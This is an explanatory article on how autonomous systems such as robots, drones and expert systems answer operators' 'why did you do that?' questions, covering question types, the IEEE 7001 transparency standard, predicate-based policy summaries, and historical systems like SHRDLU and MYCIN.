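# How autonomous systems answer "why did you do that?" in the operator's language

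## What does an operator want to know when asking "why did you do that?"

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human commands. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, survey drones and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. The operator is the person who supervises or works with the system. Most operators did not build the system and could not read its code, so when it does something unexpected, the obvious way to find out why is to ask it in ordinary language. Research on explainable autonomous systems studies how to build machines that can answer such questions, and how far people can rely on the answers.

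In an invented example, a drone photographs a field in parallel strips. At the end of each strip, it checks the battery and the wind. It returns home if the battery is below 30% or the wind is above 12 m/s, and otherwise starts the next strip. At the end of the sixth strip, the battery is at 25% and the wind is at 15 m/s. The drone returns home with part of the field unphotographed, and the operator wants to know why.

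The part of the system that selects actions is the controller. In the drone it is a few lines of hand-written code; in other systems it is a neural network that learned its behaviour from data. What the controller works on is the state, meaning the values of the variables that describe the system and its surroundings at one moment: battery charge, wind speed, position, strips still to fly. The policy is the rule, explicit or learned, by which the controller maps each state to an action. The drone's policy fits on two lines:

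- if battery < 30% or wind > 12 m/s, turn back;
- otherwise, start the next strip.

Finally, the trace is the time-ordered record of what the system perceived, decided and did. The drone's trace might include an entry for the end of the fifth strip (battery 33%, wind 10 m/s, start next strip) and one for the end of the sixth (battery 25%, wind 15 m/s, turn back).

Operators have practical reasons for asking. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes a person working alongside an agent on a search-and-rescue mission. When the agent fails at a task or finishes it in a strange way, the person needs to know why in order to decide what to do about it. The drone's operator likewise fetches a fresh battery if the battery was the reason, or waits for better weather if it was the wind.

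### Five questions that sound alike

An operator who asks "Why did you turn back?" wants the reason for one action the system took. To answer, the system needs the state at that moment and the part of the policy that applied to it. Both of the drone's conditions held, and deciding which one counts as the cause is harder than it looks.

An operator who asks "why did you do that?" may want to know a cause or a purpose. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a hypothetical household robot that is sent to fetch a cold fizzy drink and heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked why, it could answer that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, or that it wants to make sure the user has a cold drink later. The first answer explains how the action came about ("how come?"), while the second explains what the action is meant to achieve ("what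 for?"). The drone's code can support only the first kind of answer, because it contains nothing about getting home safely. Whoever chose the 30% figure had that purpose in mind, and the drone could report it only if the designer had recorded it somewhere the drone could retrieve it.

An operator often has a particular alternative in mind, as in "Why did you turn back instead of starting the seventh strip?" A question of the form "why X instead of F?" is a contrastive question, and F, the action not taken, is the foil. According to Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, people often ask in this form, sometimes leaving the foil unspoken. (A BDI agent is a program built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) He uses the foil to filter the reasons. In his example, an office agent picks up its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The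 answer to "Why did you get your own card?" gives six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" gives two, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that one. The second answer is shorter because the system can use the foil to identify which part of the story the operator already accepts.

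To answer it, though, the system needs information about something that did not happen. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff describes two ways to supply this. Either the log records the alternatives available at the time, or the explaining program goes back to the controller and explores what else it might have selected. This is easy for the drone when the question is about the two actions in its policy, since whatever triggered one ruled out the other. If the operator asks why the drone did not land where it was, however, the trace contains nothing about landing, and the correct answer is that the policy cannot select it.

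"Why did you believe the wind was at 15 m/s?" goes a level deeper, to a belief, which is a value that the system stores and acts on as true. To answer, the system has to report which instrument and readings it used and how it calculated the wind speed from them. This matters because a controller can follow its policy exactly and still do the wrong thing if a reading is bad. Winikoff gives the example of an imagined crash in which an investigator asks a self-driving car why it did not stop for a pedestrian. The car answers that another vehicle was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. Further questions reveal that the car gave priority to avoiding the vehicles around it because its image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian, who was partly hidden by packages, as human. The first answer was true but incomplete, and an investigator who stopped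 there would have missed the fault.

The operator may also want the general rule, as in "When would you turn back?" That rule is in the policy rather than in any single entry of the trace, which covers only the states that the system actually met. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) uses the common distinction between local explanations, which concern one specific event, and global ones, which concern how the system works overall. Its nearest question type is "how to be?", which asks what would have to change in the inputs to bring about a given outcome. For the drone, the full answer is that a seventh strip requires a battery at 30% or more and wind at 12 m/s or less. A neural network with millions of weights contains no such statement, so somebody has to construct a short summary of when it acts and check it.

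To answer "What would you do if the battery were at 50% and the wind at 14 m/s?", a system needs a policy it can run on an imagined state. The drone's rule returns "turn back" for those two numbers. People seldom specify a state so precisely. If someone asks a care robot what it would do if they fell down, the robot has to work out how a fall would appear to its sensors before it can apply its policy.

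Hypothetical questions are easy to confuse with contrastive ones because both mention something that did not happen. In Winikoff's distinction, an operator asking a contrastive question gives two outcomes and asks what made the difference, while an operator asking a hypothetical question specifies what is different and asks what the outcome would be.

Most research has focused on "why" questions, but there is some evidence that users care at least as much about other kinds. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects 1,893 questions that 100 participants asked household robots after watching short videos of the robots at work or reading about them. The questions fall into 12 categories, from simple details of execution to behaviour in hypothetical situations. Participants asked less often about how the robot would handle a difficult situation or make sure that it behaved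 correctly, but they ranked these questions as the most important for a robot to be able to answer. Self-described novices also asked different questions from more experienced participants. An engineer who decides what a robot should explain by counting how often each question is asked would therefore get the priorities wrong, and one who asks only colleagues might too.

### From the question to the answer

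Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the name "explainable agency" to an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. Their main example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out with little or no contact, and then answers a human supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They say the robot should explain the choices it made while planning, including the options it passed over, and report what it did in as much or as little detail as required. It should also account for the points where events departed from the plan, and give all its explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

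Systems could do parts of this well before 2017. Early expert systems, programs that applied stored knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis, could replay the reasoning behind a conclusion. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers built simulated combat agents that recorded their decisions during a mission and explained them afterwards on request. Langley and colleagues objected that the expert systems dealt with one decision at a time and that the combat agents reacted to events without making plans of their own. They knew of no system that met all four demands.

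Their design for one has three elements: a representation of states and actions in terms people understand, a memory that records what the agent considered and did, and a way to retrieve answers from that memory. The third element handles the operator's question in several steps.

The system first has to work out what "that" refers to. If a drone slowed, turned and climbed within a few seconds, the operator may mean any of these actions or all of them together. The system also has to determine what kind of question it is and whether the operator has an unspoken foil in mind, meaning an alternative to the action that they did not mention. Langley and colleagues would let the agent ask for clarification. Winikoff's method for BDI agents handles an unspoken foil without asking. It considers every alternative that could have replaced the action and keeps any reason that would help explain the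 choice over at least one of them. The answer is then less likely to miss the reason the operator wanted, but it is longer.

Next the system finds the relevant moment in the trace, which for the drone is the entry at the end of the sixth strip. In a machine with several decision-making components, the system must also find the one responsible, and Winikoff suggests tagging each action, as the system performs it, with the component that generated it. This works only if the trace includes the right information. A complete trace could be very large, so designers have to choose what to record before they know what anyone will ask.

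To give the reason, the system then has to pick out the values that made the policy return "turn back". The entry for the sixth strip may also hold the drone's position, its altitude, the number of photographs taken and the temperature of the motors. Nearly all of this information, though true, is useless to the operator.

Last, the system puts the reason into words, turning a number in the log into something like "the battery was low". How much to say depends on who is asking. The CoBots are robots that carry items and guide visitors around a building at Carnegie Mellon University. *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016) contrasts a developer, who may expect a long account of a CoBot's journey, including battery levels, with a visitor who only wants to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

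A mistake at any step spoils the answer, and the operator often can't tell which step failed. For example, "I turned because I had reached the end of the strip" is a clear sentence, but it explains the drone's fifth turn and not its sixth.

### The IEEE 7001 standard

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, the international engineering association. The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In the paper's abbreviated wording for robots, level 1 for users is a manual and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in displayed or spoken text, and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?". The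 paper leaves level 5 undefined, but *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition from the August 2021 draft: a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. The IEEE published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022).

Two of the five kinds of question thus each have their own level, and a manual can cover the general rule. Contrastive questions have no level, and Winikoff and colleagues set out to fill this gap with their scoresheet.

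For accident investigators, the levels describe what the trace records. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors. Level 3 adds high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Level 2 would be enough for the drone, because anyone with the readings and the fixed two-line rule can work out the reason afterwards. The readings alone are not enough if the policy changes during use, as it does in a system that keeps learning.

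None of this requires a manufacturer to build a "why" function. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that doesn't need levels 3 and 4 because it has few behaviours and shows them with lights and sounds. They also judged in 2021 that both levels were beyond the state of the art in robotics. When Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers late that year, 10 said they were likely to provide level 3 and 14 said the same of level 4. The sample was small and recruited largely through professional networks, so these figures are weak evidence about industry as a whole. The interviews that followed are more informative. One designer who was shown level 3 asked what granularity to aim for, which the standard does not specify.

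It is firmer on honesty, since its definition of transparency covers only information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful to the recipient. These requirements can conflict. The working group argued over whether a system should give people a plain log or an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors that the log does not contain. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the action, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. An operator can judge plausibility immediately but usually cannot check faithfulness directly, which is why Winikoff and colleagues warn that an invented explanation may be worse than none.

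## How are a machine's internal values turned into the operator's words?

A robot's trace for one moment might hold a position of (14.2, 3.7), a heading of 92 degrees and several hundred distance readings from a laser scanner. The operator who watched it turn thinks of a hallway, a door and a person coming the other way. Before the robot can give a reason, somebody has to connect these numbers to the operator's words. Designers can do this in advance, by building the words into the robot's model of the world, or they can leave the controller unchanged and fit words to its behaviour afterwards.

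### Storing the world in two vocabularies

In *A Robotic World Model Framework Designed to Facilitate Human-robot Communication*, Lomas, Cross and colleagues (2011) at Lockheed Martin's research laboratories took the first approach. Their robot describes its surroundings in two layers. The lower layer is a set of grids laid over the floor plan. One grid records which cells are free or occupied, another lists the objects in each cell from bottom to top ("table, plate, apple"), and a third records the terrain. The upper layer is a network whose nodes stand for objects, such as a chair, a key or a person. Each node carries attributes such as the object's colour and when the robot last sensed it. The links between nodes are relations like "near" and "above".

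Translation functions connect the layers, with a separate function for each attribute. One converts the red, green and blue values from a camera into the name of a colour. Another converts "near A" into "within 2 metres of A's position". Researchers use the term "grounding" for the link between a word and the measurements that make it apply. The designer chooses the 2-metre limit, and an operator who would call a key 3 metres from the desk "near" it is using a different definition from the robot's.

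The team tested the design in two simulated scenarios set in a burning building. In the first, trapped people asked the robot to open a locked door and told it that a key was near the desk in a certain room. The robot marked the key's most likely position around the desk on its grid, so an ordinary route planner with no information about desks could plan a path to it. In the second, a rescuer asked how to get to the fire extinguisher, and the robot gave directions in terms of the upper layer instead of coordinates. Both scenarios assumed that the robot could already recognise objects and understand speech. The simulations therefore tested how words were stored and translated, but not whether a real robot would have the right objects in its upper layer.

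*Explaining robot actions* (Lomas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a person who asks a robot, "Why did you turn left there?" and gets the answer "I detected a person at the end of the hallway." The robot made the decision with a mathematical planner that contains no such sentence. For the answer to be right, the robot must have the person and the hallway in its vocabulary, and the person must have changed the route the planner chose. A two-layer world model supplies only the vocabulary, so a robot that detected a person but turned left because of a blocked door could give the same answer.

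Robots have since become much better at naming what is around them. Slides from Lockheed Martin (2025) show a world model with a three-dimensional mesh at the bottom, objects and moving agents in the layer above, and places above those. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) describes ConceptGraphs, a system that does not depend on a fixed list of object names. It reports that a robot given a picture of Michael Jordan and a request for "something he would play with" found a basketball. However, identifying an object does not establish whether it influenced the robot's last turn.

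### Turning a question into a search of the log

The robot also has to translate the operator's words into its own terms to work out which of its records a question refers to. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, did this for the CoBots, Carnegie Mellon's office robots. A CoBot's software modules exchange messages on more than 50 topics, and the robot logs every message for debugging. Perera and Veloso used these logs as the robot's memory.

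One approach uses a few operations on the system's log, such as finding the largest, smallest, average or total value of a quantity. Each operation has filters that select records by task, object, person, place or period. For example, the question "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" becomes an instruction to take all book deliveries and return the largest distance.

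The program first uses a statistical model to label each word by its role in the question, so that "farthest" is an operation, "delivering" is a task and "what was the" can be ignored. It then looks up each labelled phrase in a table of groundings, which links "farthest" to the maximum and "Manuela's office" to room F8002. The table also records how often each link has applied. If users had meant the average by "usual" nine times and the maximum once, the program would give the average a probability of 0.9. When a phrase is missing from the table, the robot asks the user what it means and stores the reply. The U.S. Army's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* describes a robot that similarly asks its human teammates clarifying questions to learn new words, concepts and actions.

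Perera and Veloso tested their program on 133 questions collected from 20 people, starting with an empty table. By the end, the robot handled about five questions in seven without a mistake or a request for help. New expressions kept appearing, and many came up only once, although a few phrases were very common. A longer trial would probably have made requests for help rarer without ending them.

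Their robot also gives what they call a checkable answer, which includes the data behind it. Asked for its shortest task, it answers "42 seconds" and adds that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. Another sample answer in the paper shows why this is useful. It reports 14 escort tasks with a total time of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds. Dividing 2,163 by 14 gives 154.5, so a user can see that something is wrong, which they couldn't have done from the average alone.

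These operations use times and distances already in the log. A "why" question is harder because the log may record that the robot turned left but not the condition that made it turn.

### Describing behaviour with predicates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) takes the second approach, fitting words to the behaviour of a finished controller. The method works for both hand-written and learned controllers because it relies only on what the controller does.

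A programmer first annotates the robot's code to mark which functions count as actions and which variables belong to the state. As the robot runs, the annotated program records the state each time the controller takes an action. The explaining program uses these records to build a behavioural model, which lists the recorded states, the action the controller took in each, and the state that followed. If the controller is a neural network, this model is much easier to search than the network's weights.

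The operator's question has to fit one of a few templates, such as "When do you...?", "What do you do when...?" or "Why didn't you...?" The template determines which states the program collects. For "When do you turn back?", it collects every state in which the controller turned back. These states may fill thousands of rows of numbers, which the program then has to describe briefly.

The system uses predicates, which are true-or-false tests on its state, each paired with a phrase in ordinary language. For the survey drone, a programmer could pair the test "battery < 30%" with the phrase "the battery is low", and the test "wind > 12 m/s" with "the wind is strong". Applying every predicate to a state turns its numbers into a row of true and false values, and many different states produce the same row. Programs built around explicit goals can use a similar dictionary of phrases.

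The program then looks for the smallest logical expression that covers the target states and leaves out the rest. Take two predicates, C1 and C2, and suppose that the target states are those where C1 is true and C2 is false, together with those where both are false. Written out in full, the description is:

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

Both halves contain "not C2", so the expression is equivalent to "(C1 or not C1) and not C2". The bracket is always true, which leaves:

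not C2

C1 has dropped out because it makes no difference to the action. Suppose that C1 is "the wind is strong", C2 is "the drone is turning", and the action is taking a photograph. The traces contain photographs taken in strong wind and in light wind, but none taken during a turn. The long description, "I take photographs when the wind is strong and I am not turning, or when the wind is not strong and I am not turning", simplifies to "I take photographs when I am not turning." Engineers use the same kind of algebra to simplify electronic circuits.

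The search takes more computation as the vocabulary grows. Two predicates allow four combinations of true and false, ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. A description can also be wrong if the recorded traces leave out some combinations. If the wind was never strong on a flight where the battery was still good, then "I turn back when the battery is low" fits every recorded return but is wrong about the policy. The program can correct the description only after a flight or simulation includes the missing combination.

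The program builds its reply by putting the phrases for the surviving predicates into a sentence template. To answer a "why didn't you" question, it also describes the states in which the controller does take the action, compares them with the current state, and reports the difference. Hayes and Shah's parts-inspection robot, for example, answers, "I didn't inspect the part because the stock feed signal is off," so someone who has never seen its code knows to check the stock feed.

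The three case studies each used a different type of controller. The inspection robot ran hand-written conditional code. The parts-delivery robot used a table it had learned by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by numerical rewards. In the third task, a neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning, moved a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Pole balancing is the hardest of the three to put into words because its state consists of continuous quantities, such as the pole's angle and speed. Someone has to decide how far the pole must tilt before "the pole is leaning right" becomes true, whereas an on/off signal needs no such threshold.

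Hayes and Shah also compared the machine's descriptions with an expert's. An expert can summarise what a controller is for and skip an odd exception, but the program has to account for every target state in its model, including any caused by a fault. The operator needs to know about those states. A close match with the expert's wording is therefore only weak evidence that a description is correct, since the expert may be describing how the controller should behave. A stricter check counts the states that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.

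### When the vocabulary lacks the right word

The method depends on the programmer having thought of the right predicates. Suppose the drone has a phrase for low battery but none for wind. With the battery at 60%, it turns back in a gale but carries on in calm air. The only predicate is false in both states, so no expression built from it can separate them. The program could answer "I turn back when the battery is low", which misses the returns caused by wind, or it could broaden the description to include every state with a good battery, which would also cover states where the drone carries on.

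*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) gives a system a way to notice this problem. The method answers contrastive questions, in which the user proposes an alternative plan, called the foil, and the system explains why that plan would fail or have a higher cost than its own. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues read Hayes and Shah's descriptions as covering when a controller selects an action, without trying to explain why. Their own system explains why by testing the foil in its internal model of the task.

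The vocabulary comes from the user, who lists the concepts that seem to matter. For each concept, the system trains a classifier on examples, which is a program that detects whether the concept is present in a state. One of the test tasks was the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player's character has to jump over a skull to reach a key. Suppose the user asks why the character doesn't walk left instead. The system runs this plan and finds that "move left" fails. It then lists the concepts absent from the failing state, since the missing requirement must be one of them. The candidates might be "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left".

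Next the system samples nearby states in which moving left does work. If the character can move left without being on a ladder, the system rules out being on a ladder as a requirement. It rules out "holding the key" in the same way. The remaining candidate becomes the explanation, which here is that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left. If no candidate remains, the user's list is incomplete, and the system can report this instead of giving an explanation that doesn't fit.

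When a foil would work but cost more than the agent's plan, the system looks for concepts that set a minimum cost for a step. In the game example, attacking the skull costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left, while the agent's entire plan costs 20.

A single classifier error can eliminate the correct concept. In some trials this left an empty list, the same result as when the vocabulary lacks the right word. The researchers therefore gave each candidate a probability and dropped it only when the probability fell below 0.01. The probability rises each time the concept appears in a state where the action succeeds, and it rises more for rarer concepts. If the classifiers made no errors, each appearance would double the odds that a concept is a requirement if it is present in half of all states, but would raise them by only about 1% if it is present in 99% of states. The system picked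 the right concept every time, but its confidence was only about 50% for the three foils on the game's first screen because their explanations involved common concepts, such as not being on a rope. Its confidence was 86% for a foil on another screen.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the concept lists for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves and made sure they covered the failures. Their tests on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, are more informative. Graduate students unfamiliar with the research played two versions and described the concepts they thought relevant. Six of them produced 25 distinct concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other. Both sets included the right ones. Still, these were small puzzles with one unusual rule each. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that in more complex environments,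 such concepts may not be able to approximate a system's model at all.

When the words exist, they can be much more useful than a picture. In another experiment, participants played a version of Sokoban in which a switch had to be on before they could push the box. Those who broke the rule saw either a sentence naming the missing condition or a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to. Participants who saw the sentence finished in 44 seconds on average, and those who saw the map took 134. The highlighted area included the switch, but a highlight cannot show that the switch has to be on. The sentence's advantage is unsurprising, since it stated the rule, and would have disappeared if nobody had supplied the concept of a switch being on.

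### Finding the missing word, or admitting there isn't one

A system can easily detect that no concept has passed its tests, but not that a misleading one has. If the drone has no word for wind and the sky is dark during every gale, "the sky is dark" may pass all the tests. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) warn that a system may make a similar error when it interprets what a person shows it, settling on a hypothesis made of familiar concepts when it needed a new concept. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about such hypotheses.

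Once a system detects that a word is missing, it can ask the user for one. Asking for more concepts in general may bring in many irrelevant ones, so *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes showing the user two states, one where the action fails and one where it succeeds, and asking what is present only in the second. If the first suggestion turns out to be wrong, the system can show more successful states and ask again. The drone's operator would see the two strips with equal battery charge and might well think of the wind. The system would then need examples of strong and light wind to learn the new predicate, and would still have to check that the predicate explains the returns.

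Newer work on robot planning uses large pretrained models to suggest predicates. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a method that gives a model contrasting pairs of transitions, which are changes caused by a robot's actions, and prompts it for a predicate that distinguishes them. In one test case, the robot had predicates for an empty gripper and for holding an object but lacked one for whether a plate was dirty. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly, with instructions to propose a small set of essential predicates and exclude any that concern only position and orientation or that combine other predicates.

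Both projects invent predicates to help robots plan, and the readable names are a useful by-product. A planner that uses "the plate is dirty" to choose its actions can truthfully cite it as a reason. For a separately trained neural controller, that explanation may be false, because a pretrained model can correctly identify a dirty plate from two images even if the controller was responding to the lighting. Sreedharan and colleagues would test any newly acquired concept against the system's own model before using it in an explanation, and concepts suggested by a machine need that test as much as those suggested by a person. The scoring in *SkillWrapper* also accepts an antonym of the target predicate as correct. This is reasonable for planning, where "clean" and "not dirty" carry the same information, but a program that writes sentences must track whether the predicate means "clean" or "dirty".

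Even a complete vocabulary can mislead if the operator and the machine use a word differently. *Alignment Games* (2026) calls this conceptual misalignment and gives the example of a user who finds a poster "too childish". The problem might be the colours, the lettering, the pictures or the assumed audience, so an AI system asked to make it "less childish" may change the wrong one. "The wind is strong" can also mislead, since a pilot and a farmer may imagine different wind speeds. The drone can reduce the risk by giving the measurement and its limit along with the phrase: "The wind was strong, at 15 m/s, and my limit is 12."

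An accurate description is sometimes too long. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) lists the sizes of decision trees (branching sequences of tests) for a range of controllers. The tree for a pole-balancing controller has 253 nodes, 126 of which are tests, and the one for an elevator problem has more than 16,000. Better-chosen predicates might shrink these trees, but not necessarily enough to fit in a sentence. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that a system with superhuman abilities might rely on concepts for which people have no words. It would then have to teach those concepts to its users, much as tutoring software does.

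If an operator asks such a controller "When do you push left?", the program should reply that there is no short answer. It can then offer to explain a single push, because each state follows only one path through the tree.

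## How does a system with explicit goals and rules trace an action back to its reason?

If a program stores its goals and rules as separate items and records which of them led to each action, it can answer a "why" question by following the links back from the action. This avoids much of the sampling and testing needed to explain a finished controller in words.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT more than fifty years ago, could trace its actions back to their reasons. It moved toy blocks and pyramids around a simulated table in response to typed English. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes the system and includes a long sample dialogue. In it, the user tells the program to stack up two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, and later asks about a green pyramid that the program picked up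 along the way.

The user asks for a reason five times in a row, three times with the words "why did you do that?" The program answers that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, and that it did this to clean off the red cube. It cleaned off the red cube to put it on a large green cube, and it did that to build the stack. Asked why it built the stack, it answers "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU carries out a command by breaking it into subgoals, which may have subgoals of their own. These form a tree with the user's command at the top, and the program keeps selected parts of the tree in memory. It answers each "why" with the goal one level up. When the user asks how it achieved a goal, such as building a stack, it lists the steps one level below that goal. It also checks that the event in the question took place. When asked why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies that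 it can't explain a non-existent event.

All five answers give purposes or a command. None gives a condition, such as the pyramid standing on the cube that the program needed to move. SHRDLU's task was also easier than a real robot's. Winograd gave it the shape, size, colour and location of every object, so it never had to justify a belief that came from a bad sensor reading.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

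MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, could explain its actions by giving conditions as well as purposes. It used about 600 if-then rules to identify the bacteria causing a severe infection and recommend antibiotics. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it. Finding out whether an unknown condition in a rule was true became a new goal, and if no rule could supply the answer, the program prompted the doctor for it.

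When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can reply with WHY instead of an answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established about the organism, including that it is rod-shaped. It adds that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism.

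HOW goes down the tree instead. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established one of the three facts, it names the rule it used. For another fact, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

Both commands rely on a record called the history tree. Each node holds a goal and shows whether the program pursued it by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The tree also records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed, so MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion.

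MYCIN translated its rules into English using templates. Its designers built the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function a template with blanks to fill in. The program could then translate any rule made from those functions, including new ones, without anyone writing a separate description for it.

MYCIN's interpreter decides which rules to try, but the explanation routines cannot read its code. According to Scott and colleagues, the programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into each routine. The explanations are therefore faithful only as long as that understanding matches the interpreter. If a programmer changed how MYCIN chose its rules without updating the routines, it could give fluent but false explanations.

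### Why the rule is there

MYCIN has a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. When asked for its reason, the program can cite the rule and the patient's age. It cannot explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, because nobody put this information into the rule base. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey came across this problem when he tried to teach medical students with GUIDON, a tutoring program that could show them MYCIN's rules but could not justify them.

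The rules lacked several kinds of justification. Some rules rest on a definition or an everyday fact, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, and stating that definition or fact is enough to justify them. Rules based on cause and effect also need an explanation of how the cause produces the effect. For example, one rule links steroids to infection by certain bacteria, including *E. coli*, because steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Without that explanation, a student can memorise the rule but has little idea when it might fail.

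MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. The person who wrote a rule might have had a good medical reason to list "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but the rule contained only the order. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had entered them, so there was often no medical reason why it raised one possibility before another.

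When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken but left out. A rule's justification is therefore different from a record of how anyone, human or machine, applied it. MYCIN's trace could accurately record the program's reasoning without showing whether the rule was a good one.

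A programmer needs the justification for each step while writing the code, but the finished code runs without it. Swartout (1983) proposed in *XPLAIN* to preserve this justification by having a program write the code. XPLAIN refines an abstract goal step by step into a working consultation program, using a domain model, which contains facts about the subject, and domain principles, which prescribe what to do. It records how each piece of code came from the goal, facts and principles in a refinement structure. To justify a step, XPLAIN looks it up in this record.

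The survey drone's code contains the test "battery < 30%", and a trace can report only that the battery was at 25%. If the drone were programmed in XPLAIN's way, the automatic programmer would derive the 30% limit from a principle such as "turn back while there is enough charge to get home", a fact such as "the flight home can use up to 25% of the battery", and a safety margin of 5%. The drone could then give all three when asked why the limit is 30%. An operator who knows that the flight home from this field uses only 10% could see that the limit is too cautious here.

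*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes how Swartout tested the idea on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the drug digitalis for heart patients. XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the program, and he judged the new explanations superior to the old ones. This approach requires somebody to write down the facts and principles first, and code that a programmer adds by hand afterwards has no recorded justification.

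### Simulated pilots and soldiers

MYCIN and the digitalis program gave advice in consultations, whereas a simulated fighter pilot acts throughout a mission, tracking other aircraft and revising its decisions as the situation changes. Human pilots go through a debriefing after each mission, and in 1994 Lewis Johnson built a program called Debrief that let an artificial pilot do the same.

In his example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and returns to its patrol. To explain a decision, Debrief recalls the situation in which the pilot made it and replays the decision with some details changed. If the pilot no longer fires when the surveillance plane's confirmation is missing, the confirmation was one of the reasons. The replays also show what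 else the pilot might have done in slightly different circumstances. Debrief then learns to recognise similar situations, in which the pilot would make the same decision for the same reasons.

This method needs a decision-making program that it can run again and an accurate memory of the situation, but not a stored link from every action to its reason. If the memory leaves out something that influenced the pilot, Debrief cannot vary it and so cannot detect its effect.

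Ten years later, Michael van Lent and colleagues added explanations to Full Spectrum Command, a military training game made by academic researchers and commercial game developers. They called the feature "explainable artificial intelligence", which later became the name of the whole field. It summarised the events of a session, flagged the important ones and explained the behaviour of the computer-controlled soldiers. A later version was a portable module that let trainees ask the simulated soldiers about their actions, status and goals. Explaining actions to trainees is hard because they may not know the tactics needed to understand the answers. For example, a soldier may truthfully answer that it followed its unit's orders, but that doesn't much help a trainee who doesn't understand why anyone would give those orders.

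### Beliefs, goals and plans

This kind of explanation is part of the design of BDI agents, which store their beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. A plan is a recipe for responding to a goal or event, with a condition that must hold before the agent can use it. An intention is a plan that the agent has adopted and partly carried out. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a project page for the agent programming language GOAL, points out that people also explain their actions by their beliefs and goals. The agent's records are therefore already in roughly the form an operator expects.

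Programmers can draw such an agent as a goal-plan tree. Under each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and under each plan are the actions and smaller goals it consists of. The agent needs only one successful plan for a goal, but it normally has to complete every step of the plan it chooses. For a version of the survey drone with explicit goals, part of the tree might look like this:

- Goal: photograph the whole field
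  - Plan A, if the battery and wind are within limits: fly the next strip
  - Plan B, if either is outside its limit: return and finish later
    - Action: turn back
    - Action: land
    - Goal: be ready to fly again

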